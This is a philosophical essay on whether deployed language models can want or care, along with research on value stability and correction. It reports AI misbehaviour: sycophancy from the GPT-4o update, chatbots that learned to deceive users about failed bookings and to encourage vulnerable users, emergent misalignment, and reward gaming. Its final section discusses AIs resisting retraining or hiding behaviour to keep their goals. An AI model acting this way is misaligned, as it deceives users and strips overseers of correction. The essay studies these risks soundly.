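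If the premise is right, Ruth stops caring about her brother when the drug takes effect and starts again an hour later. That sounds wrong, but a good theory of desire might give us a reason to accept it.

### Wanting as a kind of learning

The theory most favorable to the premise comes from Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which he wrote with Nomy Arpaly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes this reward theory as the view that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, neither a push to act nor a pleasant feeling is essential to wanting something.

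*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. The partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or the approval it expressed.

Schroeder's theory implies that Ruth still wants her brother to recover during the hour when she gets no reward signals. The theory is about what philosophers call standing desires, as opposed to occurrent desires, which are affecting a person at the moment. A man can have a standing desire for new skates for months while rarely thinking about them, and he keeps it even under anesthetic. Schroeder thinks such a desire consists in how the parts of the reward system are connected, so that a thought of the skates would help produce a reward signal if it occurred. Pober compares this to a light bulb that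 a switch can turn on. The drug stops Ruth's reward signals for an hour but leaves these connections in place.

A separate program, the reward model, produced the language model's rewards during training, and the developers disconnected it before deployment. Even during training, only the reward model represented answers as good, while the network that wrote them just had its weights adjusted. The whole training setup might count as wanting good answers, but on this theory the network itself never wanted anything, so disconnecting the reward model did not remove any desire from it.

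One possible exception is a frozen network that still learns from rewards, since the theory requires reward-based learning but not changes to the weights. Wang and colleagues' frozen networks learned from rewards through their activity alone, so they might qualify while rewards were reaching them. A chatbot would qualify only if it really learned from rewards in its context, and the evidence for that is weak so far.

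#### Received or expected reward?

Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the wrong part of the reward system. The system compares the reward an animal receives with the reward it expected, and they identify desires with the part that registers the reward received. Pober imagines Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child and buys one decades later. Homer's mouth waters, but the bar tastes far too sweet and he gets no reward. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he didn't want it. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer wanted it very much, and proposes that to want something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding. He also argues that a desire has to exist before the action it explains, but the reward comes afterward.

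Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option and rejected it because expectations can be true or false and desires can't. Pober replies that desires already involve representations, so he sees no reason why they shouldn't represent something too.

On Pober's version, if the drug leaves Ruth's learned expectations alone, good news from the hospital would still raise them, so she would have an active desire as well as a standing one. She would then resemble the toy learner with a learning rate of zero, which keeps an expectation it can no longer revise. But Pober still defines the relevant state by its role in producing learning signals, so a frozen network that merely predicted reward would not count as wanting it.

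#### Could something want without acting or feeling?

Critics of the reward theory object that it allows a creature to want sunny days without being able to move or feel, as long as it learns from them in the right way. Schroeder replies that desire is a natural kind, so scientists have to discover its nature. We start from what desires typically do, such as causing actions, and then look in the brain for whatever does those things. The search might turn up something surprising, just as nobody could have guessed what water is made of by drinking it. He thinks the search leads to the dopamine system, though a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the book's major claims often questionable.

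This defense makes the theory less useful to the objection. If we applied the same method to a language model, we would look for whatever produces the model's actions, and in deployment that can't be a reward signal. A defender could insist that whatever we found would be a different kind of thing from human desire. We would then need another word for it, but we would still want to know whether it moves the model to help people.

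### Wanting as a pattern of action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is that wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. During her hour Ruth would still phone the hospital if she thought it would help her brother, so she still wants him to recover. The model's dispositions depend on its weights and input, so a copy from the last day of training has the same desires, given the same input, as the copy people use the next morning.

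A well-known objection is Warren Quinn's case of Radioman, which Pober describes. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. A language model that opens every reply with a compliment might be similar. A defender can answer that turning a knob is only one way to get a radio playing. It would be more plausible that Radioman wanted the radios on if he also replaced dead batteries and looked for a power outlet. Likewise, it would be more plausible that the model wanted to please people if it found new ways to do so when compliments annoyed them.

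Interpretationists look at behavior even more broadly. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behavior well, whatever its internal mechanism. If a woman's caring about her brother explains how she has treated him over forty years, a single hour makes little difference to that explanation. Others also consider the mechanism. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act.

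Caring about a person may take more than wanting something for them. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks it includes acting for the person's own sake, paying attention to how they are doing, and feeling fear when they are in danger and relief when they are safe. A deployed model could meet the first two conditions. If feelings are essential, whether the model cares would depend on whether it has them, which is a different question from whether anything is rewarding it.

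#### Is consistent choice enough?

Language models make consistent choices between outcomes, which some researchers take as evidence that they have values. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these choices reflect anything that motivates the models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or another. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94% of the choices they had set aside for checking.

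They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the models that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the piece won. In an example from the companion essay *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a winning essay about bike lanes would save 60 giant pandas. Three language models judged pairs of pieces without knowing what had been at stake. If the difference between the prompts had no effect, each side would win about half the time.

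| Difference between the two prompts | Side counted | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | High-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea to make an effort, or none | Plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | World-class | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

*Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that models wrote better when told to try harder, but not when outcomes they had ranked highly were at stake. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives, they wrote no better than when nothing was at stake.

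A reader of that essay suggested that the models knew the scenario was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did make the writing worse, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. No people took the test, so we don't know whether a professional translator would do better work for elephants than for cockroaches. She might care a lot about elephants and still do her usual work for both.

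*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to suggest otherwise, since how motivated models said they were by different tasks matched which ones they chose. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?* notes that such reports might just be predictions of how well the model would do. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

Their result counts against the idea that consistent choice is enough for desire. It doesn't refute the action-based theory, because that theory requires a disposition to do whatever would bring about the outcome, and choosing from a list is only one thing a model can do. If the models believed the sponsor, they had an easy way to help the pandas and didn't use it. An interpretationist can likewise say that, given all their behavior, the models seem to want to avoid helping with bioweapons but don't seem to want to save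 pandas.

Some of the choices also depend heavily on wording. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) found that most models prefer equal splits when dividing money, but that changes to the prompt, such as hiding the social context, can shift this preference. This doesn't necessarily mean the models' values are shallow, since a generous person might also keep the money if nobody told her there was someone to share it with.

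### Wanting as the result of a history

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske looked at how a system came to act as it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates his theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Because eating them is rewarding, learning connects that state to pecking. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the link between the state and red pellets is part of why the bird learned to peck.

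Butlin thinks this isn't demanding enough, because it would count AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures from labeled examples, as an agent. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. He also requires the learning to be sensitive to how an output affects what happens afterward. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the score, meets this requirement because it can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but makes points available later.

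Butlin also considers whether such a program is still an agent once engineers freeze it. He prefers to say that an action is an output with the right kind of cause, though one could instead say that an agent must be able to learn, which would rule out a frozen program. What DQN learned in training still causes its moves, so on his view it is still an agent. Ruth remains an agent during her hour for the same reason.

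On Butlin's account, whether a language model is an agent depends partly on how it was trained. He argued in 2022 that a model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning can change this, because each word the model writes becomes part of its next input and the reward depends on the whole answer. Direct preference optimization instead uses judgments of existing answers, though in theory it aims at the same policy as reinforcement learning. So by Butlin's criteria, one model could be pursuing a goal while another with the same weights only mimics something that does. He accepts this kind of result for programs that learn to copy an agent's moves.

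Philosophers raise a similar objection using the swampman, an exact copy of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. A swamp copy of Ruth would worry about the brother and phone the hospital, but she has no history of learning, so on this account she isn't an agent. Butlin thinks this is right, and argues that a theory based only on what happens just before an output would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But anyone who had to rely on the copy would want to know what she would do next, and her missing history makes no difference to that.

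### Values as learned concepts

Beren Millidge locates human values mainly in concepts that people learn from their culture. In his account, which he calls highly speculative, the brain learns a concept such as loyalty much as a language model does, by predicting what people say and do. At first the concept doesn't matter to the person, but the brain learns to treat it as good, partly because other people approve of loyal behavior. This value then spreads to concepts the person associates with it. A man who likes one policy and keeps hearing his friends praise it together with an unrelated one may come to like the second policy too.

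Millidge thinks innate rewards give people in rich countries little guidance once they are fed and safe. They then plan by asking what someone in their position should do, and answer from their learned picture of the world. This kind of planning can bypass the reward system. Ruth could therefore keep looking after her brother during the hour by planning around what she knows a good sister does.

Language models learn from text many of the same concepts that people have, so on this account a deployed model could have something close to human values. But the concepts also have to guide what the model does. Millidge considers it unsettled whether training with rewards makes a model care about those concepts for their own sake.

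Byrnes objects that innate rewards keep operating when people are fed and safe. He puts impressing friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge agrees that status is directly rewarding, but answers that a person's culture determines what brings status, so the same drive can produce a monk in one society and a soldier in another. If Byrnes is right, Ruth might still know during her hour what a good sister does but make less effort to do it.

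### Comparing the verdicts

The table shows whether Ruth and the model can care under each account, assuming they otherwise behave as they should. It also includes the view that an agent must be able to learn, which Butlin rejects.

| Account | Ruth on an ordinary day | Ruth during the hour | Model in training | Model in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward theory | Yes | Yes, as a standing desire | Perhaps the whole setup, but not the network | No |
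| Revised reward theory | Yes | Yes, perhaps actively | Perhaps the whole setup, but not the network | No |
| Action-based theory | Yes | Yes, if she would still act | Yes, once its dispositions are stable | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if this explains its behavior well | Yes, on the same condition |
| Historical account | Yes | Yes | Increasingly, as it learns | Yes, if it had the right training |
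| Must be able to learn | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Learned concepts | Yes | Yes, perhaps with less effort | Yes, if the concepts guide it | Yes, on the same condition |

If present reward settled where caring resides, the answers would be yes, no, yes and no. Only the view that caring requires the ability to learn gives this pattern, and that view is hard to apply consistently. If Ruth keeps her ability to learn while the drug blocks it, a developer could say the same of a frozen model, because anyone who has the weights can resume training. Ruth's teaching circuits are still part of her, whereas a separate program trains the model, but it isn't obvious why that should decide whether either of them cares about a patient this afternoon.

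Most accounts treat training and deployment alike, although only training involves reward. Even in training, the model receives no reward while it answers. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that a simple network trained with reward gets it only after processing the input. A model in training and a deployed copy with the same weights would perform the same computation when answering a frightened patient, so if concern for the patient motivates one, it also motivates the other.

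Dopamine affects how hard an animal works in the moment as well as what it learns, so the drug could weaken Ruth's actions at once. Deployment, by contrast, doesn't change how the model produces its next answer. The objection depends on deployment removing something that had been helping to move the model, which doesn't happen with an ordinary language model.

A system can also evaluate its options when nothing is rewarding it. Butlin gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which uses a trained value network to judge possible future positions and favors moves that lead to good ones. It does this during play without receiving a reward signal or learning. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* argues that systems that search ahead in this way are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Butlin contrasts such evaluation with turning left at a junction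 because of past conditioning. A chatbot's kindness might also be a conditioned response, so researchers have to look for evaluation inside the network.

### Can a deployed model know without caring?

According to the reward theory, a deployed model wants nothing, so every deployed model that understands people knows without caring. This would not help the objection much, because the objection was meant to weaken an argument for a gap between knowing and caring, and the theory puts that gap in every frozen model. We also could not predict much about a model's behavior from this gap, since a model that wants nothing in Schroeder's sense might still protect patients' interests reliably for years.

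According to both the action-based theory and interpretationism, a model that represents a person's wishes correctly but has no general tendency to act on them knows those wishes without caring about them. The late version of o3 may be an example, because it recalled that OpenAI's leaders wanted promises kept and then broke one.

On a historical account, a model's caring can fall short even when its behavior is perfect. Suppose two models give patients identical advice, but one was rewarded in training when patients recovered and the other when patients clicked a button marked "helpful". Both can identify what patients need, but training selected the second model's advice for getting clicks. The models might differ visibly only when a patient needs advice that she won't like.

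On Millidge's account, the gap exists when a model has a concept, and perhaps even speaks well of it, but the concept doesn't guide its behavior. People have gaps like this too. Byrnes cites Scott Alexander's example of someone who finds the thought of studying Swahili rewarding but actual study unpleasant, so they keep intending to study and never do.

#### Evidence from inside a frozen network

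In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something inside language models that evaluates options. They had two open models choose between tasks drawn from a pool of 6,000, gave each task a score that fitted the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' internal activity. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they then raised the activity along the probe's direction for one task and lowered it for the other. When the change was large enough, the model chose the raised task about 99% of the time. Equally large changes in a random direction had no effect.

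They also told Gemma to play an evil character. Its weights, and so its stored knowledge, were unchanged, but the probe now rated harmful requests above harmless ones. A comparison probe based on a separate program's reading of the same conversation did not show this reversal. The probe therefore seems to track how good an option is for the character the model is playing, not just what the option is about.

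At least one network, with no reward acting on it, contained something that rated options and influenced which one it chose. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that nothing can evaluate a plan once training stops. But the choices were between tasks, so they may be weak evidence about concern for people. And if a model plays characters, as Marks and colleagues propose, the preferences may belong to the character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of separate preferences underneath the character's.

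The steering experiment also doesn't show that choices can change while knowledge stays the same. The direction that predicts preferences also separates true statements from false ones, so steering along it may alter what the model treats as true.

#### An experiment with small updates

Researchers could test this directly by giving copies of one model small amounts of further training and measuring knowledge and choice separately. For example, the model could advise patients who have said in various ways how they want to hear bad news. The researchers would ask the model what each patient wants, then see what it does when a clinic would prefer something else.

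| Copy of the model | Identifies the patient's wish | Acts on what it thinks the wish is |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% |
| After one small update | 95% | 30% |
| After a different small update | 60% | 90% |

The copy in the middle row would know as much as the original but care less, while the copy in the last row would care as much but often be mistaken. If researchers could produce both copies, that would show that knowledge and motivation are at least partly separate in a network with no reward acting on it.

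They would need more than one question to measure knowledge. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes that an internal state counts as a belief only if it is usually accurate, fits with the system's other beliefs, appears across different subjects and helps to guide output. For example, the copy in the middle row should still predict that a vague answer will upset a patient. The tests of what the model chooses should also include unfamiliar situations in which it has to find a new way to help. Otherwise, a change in its choices might only mean that the update broke a habit.

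The reward theory implies that none of the copies wants anything, so no result of this kind would affect it. To apply the historical account, researchers would also need the training records to find out how the model's helpful behavior had been rewarded. On Millidge's account, they should find much the same concept of the patient's wishes in the original and the middle copy, but the concept should have less effect on what the middle copy does.

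The experiment could also support Belrose and Pope's picture of an integrated network. Perhaps every update large enough to change a model's choices in unfamiliar cases would also make it worse at recognizing what patients want. Knowing and caring would then be hard to separate in that model, even though it has no innate reward and is no longer learning.

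## Which values are easier to keep, and which are easier to correct?

A value can last for decades and still be bad. People who rely on a medical chatbot need its concern for patients to last, but they also need someone to be able to correct it if it turns out to be misdirected. A value is stable if it survives new experience. It is correctable if people who find a fault in it can readily change it for the better. A man who avoids dogs, and so never loses his fear of them, has a stable attitude that is hard to correct. A teenager who takes up a new cause every month is easy to talk out of any of them, good or bad.

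Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that its values will last, because developers can retrain it. Continual reward can keep changing values, but it may make a good value worse rather than correct a bad one.

### Updating values and leaving them alone

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a trade-off for a future AI built like a brain, in which a learning process keeps adjusting the system's desires to fit its reward function. Every reward function has flaws, so the longer this process runs, the more closely the desires fit those flaws too. Developers could stop updating the desires at some point while letting the AI go on learning facts, but whatever was wrong or unfinished in the desires would then remain.

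Suppose a version of the toy learner is an assistant that can either answer honestly or flatter the user. It starts out valuing honesty at 0.8 and flattery at 0.2, which is roughly what its developers want, but users rate honest answers at 0.7 and flattering ones at 0.9. The learning rate is 0.1, and the assistant gives one answer of each kind per round.

| After round | Value of honesty | Value of flattery |
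|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 14 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

After 14 rounds the assistant prefers flattery, although the learning has worked as designed. The same process can also correct bad initial values. If another assistant starts with the two values reversed, and its users rate honest answers at 0.9 and flattering ones at 0.7, it comes to prefer honesty after 14 rounds. A frozen copy would keep flattering people.

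The first assistant ends up honest if its developers stop updating it after 10 rounds, but a flatterer if they stop after 20. Byrnes calls this path-dependence. It can also occur while learning continues. Suppose the first assistant only ever gives the kind of answer it currently values more. It never flatters anyone, so its training never includes the higher ratings that flattery gets, and its value for honesty settles at 0.7. But about a dozen flattering answers, perhaps to users who had asked for compliments, would permanently switch it to flattery.

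Byrnes doubts that developers could solve the problem by stopping the updates at the right moment, because a bad motive may come first. He expects an AI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, since people show their annoyance when they catch it. Continued updating is also easier to predict, because people can examine a reward function and ask what would score well. To predict where an AI's desires will settle, they may need to know which desires it acquired first, which could depend on details of its training or even on random numbers.

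One reader of the essay objected that describing the choice as too much or too little updating suggests a safe amount in between. An AI can have both problems at once. For example, the assistant might have learned to flatter people about their essays, which users rate every day, and have no settled response to a kind of request nobody has rated.

### When a concept no longer fits

Byrnes considers path-dependence a minor problem compared with what he calls concept extrapolation. Suppose developers give an AI a strong, permanent desire to be helpful. Its concept of helpfulness is a bundle of associations, such as doing what people ask and leaving them better off, which usually go together but may not in an unfamiliar case. Byrnes's example is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might make the person happier, but they wouldn't have asked for it.

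A person who had to decide would think about the case from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes describes this as repeatedly consulting one's innate social reactions. He doesn't know what an AI without such reactions would do. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones it had never learned to value, and so become indifferent.

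He thinks people underestimate this problem because of how they use words like "flourishing". Calling something flourishing largely means calling it good. When a woman asks herself whether some strange future would count as human flourishing, she is asking whether it seems good to her, so the concept seems to apply easily to every new case. An AI with the same concept would have the associations that go with it, but not the reactions she uses to judge new cases.

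Millidge replied that language models such as Claude may already do something similar with the moral intuitions they get from training. Byrnes didn't count a model's sensible answers about science-fiction scenarios as evidence, because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. He argued that a truly unfamiliar world would be as strange to the model as ours would be to an ancient Egyptian. Millidge answered that people may not extend their values very well either. An ancient Egyptian might be appalled that we neglect the sun god Ra, and we would say that the Egyptian would agree with us after enough thought. Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this part of his argument wrongly.

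A frozen model can evaluate several descriptions of the same case within one conversation. To do this, it might use the signal that Gilg and colleagues found, which rates options and influences choices. But training produced that signal along with the rest of the model, so both may contain the same mistakes. A person's innate reactions come partly from a source other than learning and can sometimes reveal mistakes in what the person has learned. They are not a reliable check, though, since slaveholders presumably had these reactions and still kept slaves.

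### Learning from users' approval

The clearest public case of reward making a deployed model worse involves GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

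OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some to how the model used memory. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal the problem, because the model had been trained partly to be liked. People who want to correct a value need a standard other than the reward that produced it.

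Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the standing instructions in the model's context to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could quickly undo the damage reward had done to the model's behavior because it still had a frozen copy of the old weights.

Meta tested a similar signal in its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a language model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts.

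In live tests, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no such reward, and the last, whose tone had become more positive and bubbly, received 28% more. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, though the middle one lost only a little helpfulness. The reward model also sometimes marked down appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model kept ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the phrase was an easy way to get one.

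#### Harm aimed at a few users

Some effects of such training could be much harder to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes experiments with simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still advising everyone else properly.

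In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with software that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the chatbot told them about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

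Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The model scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer, but it still encouraged vulnerable users. Real users might give fewer exploitable ratings than the simulated ones did. But if a developer has millions of users, a small minority giving such ratings would be enough to cause the problem.

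A single rating may contain too little information. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behavior over different periods instead of one immediate reaction. Developers could then see which behavior a model was exploiting and penalize it. For example, if users responded well to a model's warm goodbyes but later lost interest, developers might notice.

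### Correcting the reward along the way

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI trained on human data can't go far beyond what people already know. They want future agents to rely much more on reward, learning throughout their lives from the results of their own actions. A health assistant might track someone's sleep and exercise for months and earn rewards based on measurements such as resting heart rate, rather than on an expert's opinion of its advice.

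No single measurement captures what a person wants, so they suggest a reward function that can learn. A neural network would combine many measurements into one reward, depending on the user's goal, and adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction. If the assistant improved a man's step count by ruining his sleep, his complaints would lead the network to give more weight to sleep. The assistant would learn quickly from the measurements, while a small amount of human feedback corrected the reward.

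Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, whereas the kind they propose could detect that it was causing distress and adapt. They think people could often correct a bad reward function gradually, for instance by changing it when an AI started making too many paperclips, before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee good values, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents work alone for long periods.

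Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the plan would produce an AI indifferent to people. If the reward depends on steps recorded by a fitness tracker, the AI could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the user's satisfaction, the AI could force the user to report being satisfied. Using feedback to choose among combinations of measurements doesn't help if a capable AI could exploit every combination.

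Developers already fix faulty rewards by trial and error. If a boat-racing program goes in circles to collect points, they turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, and thinks companies can correct the dishonesty of models like o3 in the same way. He expects it to fail once an AI can plan well enough to work around its developers' corrections as it would any other obstacle. For example, an AI that expects its developers to change its goals might hide what it is doing.

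The GPT-4o episode gives some support to both sides. People noticed the problem and corrected it within days, as Silver and Sutton would hope, but the users whose satisfaction was supposed to guide the model had liked the model in the trial. The model did nothing to prevent the correction, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if an AI resisted. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable AI, in which case they would have better tools by the time they needed them.

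### Damage and repair in frozen models

A frozen model doesn't pick up bad habits from its users' ratings. Its developers can copy it, try the copy in thousands of invented situations, and go back to an older version if the new one behaves badly. Nobody can do this with a person, but a person can work on her own faults. A mother who realizes she has become impatient can practice patience until it comes more easily. A frozen model can admit a mistake and do better for the rest of the conversation, or for longer if the software saves a note. But its weights don't change, so without a note it is just as likely to make the same mistake in the next conversation.

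Once training resumes, a model's values can change very quickly. Marks and colleagues described how models that learn to write insecure code without being asked may start saying that they want to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because a narrow lesson spreads to unrelated subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original experiments the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model.

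Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same thing after reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training. They traced it to patterns of internal activity that correspond to badly behaved characters, especially a toxic one. Training on only a few hundred harmless examples repaired the damage.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of these patterns. In four open models, the bad training strengthened features related to deception and manipulation and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting individual features could make well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time, or bring badly behaved ones almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text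 connected with these features and found stories of villains and domination.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether such damage destroys what a model knows about honesty. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. They then took a direction that represented honesty in the undamaged model's internal activity and used two methods to push the damaged model's activity along it.

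| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty test |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad training | 0% | 56.3% |
| After the bad training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Damaged model, first steering method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Damaged model, second steering method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The old direction still worked, so the bad training seems to have left the model's representation of honesty largely in place and changed how much it affected the answers. But steering made the model more honest than it was originally and removed only about half of the misaligned answers, so it didn't return the model to its earlier state.

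A few hundred examples repaired emergent misalignment in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but safety examples failed to stop manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because the kinds of bad behavior were different. But Williams and colleagues were also still rewarding manipulation while they added the safety examples, whereas Wang and colleagues repaired models after the bad training had ended. Bad behavior is probably easier to correct once the training that caused it has stopped.

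#### Do models drift back?

If a few hundred examples can restore good behavior, a few hundred bad ones might remove it again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-trained models tend to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining, because pretraining uses so much more data. They compare the two sets of training data to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on them, the weaker spring stretches further. Under their assumptions, further training changes how well a model fits each set in inverse proportion to its size:

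size of the data set × change in the model's fit to it = the same amount for each data set

If the pretraining text is 1,000 times as large as the data used to teach good behavior, a disturbance that worsens the model's fit to the pretraining text by 0.001 worsens its fit to the good-behavior data by 1.

To test the idea, they trained small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training behaved better at first, but a small number of unsafe examples made them deteriorate faster, until they behaved worse than models with less safe training. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behavior. The initial drop was faster in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

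In another test, the researchers saved versions of a model at successive stages of training and trained each to imitate another. Going back to an earlier stage was easier than going forward in every comparison, but sometimes the difference was tiny, such as average errors of 0.2320 and 0.2327. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested their theory across the whole of pretraining and post-training.

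A model doesn't drift back while its weights are frozen. In these experiments, models showed this tendency only when trained on bad examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the reversion mainly to examples where the well-behaved model's predictions are furthest from the new training targets, so developers might protect a model by leaving some of these out.

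Behavior learned in pretraining can also be good. Tice and colleagues found that models pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs still behaved better than others after post-training. If Ji and colleagues are right, the values a model learns early and from a lot of text should be the most stable, but also the hardest to correct if the text taught the wrong thing.

### Does good training carry over?

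Correcting a model's behavior in one situation is of limited use if it behaves as before in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success in getting corrections to carry over to new situations, using older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. When they then tested the model by putting it in fictional dilemmas itself, its misbehavior fell to about zero. It also helped to train models on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

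The company's interpretability researchers are less optimistic about such training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Marks and colleagues' idea that training selects a character may explain why a narrow bad lesson can spread so widely when good lessons often don't, though nobody has shown that it does. Insecure code that nobody asked for is strong evidence about the writer's character, whereas almost anyone might give the right answer in an obvious test of honesty, including someone who is honest only when others are checking. Good advice to a person with a difficult dilemma, with the reasons explained, may be better evidence of good character.

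A model may also act to preserve its values during training, for example by behaving as its developers want until training ends.

### Why people let their values change

Byrnes thinks we should expect this kind of resistance by default from an AI that plans to achieve distant goals. An AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting to until it succeeds, because it would stop working on the problem if it lost interest. Byrnes compares it to a man in the middle of a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament. The man refuses a drug that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, because he wants the campaign to succeed.

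People also protect particular values this way, for example by avoiding addictive drugs. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards better suit their values. An AI might have more direct methods, such as altering its own learning rate or building a successor that learns differently. Whether that would be good depends on the AI's values, because the methods that let an honest assistant avoid learning to flatter, as its developers would have wanted, could also let a dishonest one avoid correction.

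Yet people accept and often welcome large changes in what they care about. A man of 60 may be glad that he no longer wants what he wanted at 20, and call the change growing wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic would call this a rationalization, since the man had no choice about getting older. People are also selective about which changes they welcome, and may call the same process education in themselves and brainwashing in someone they dislike.

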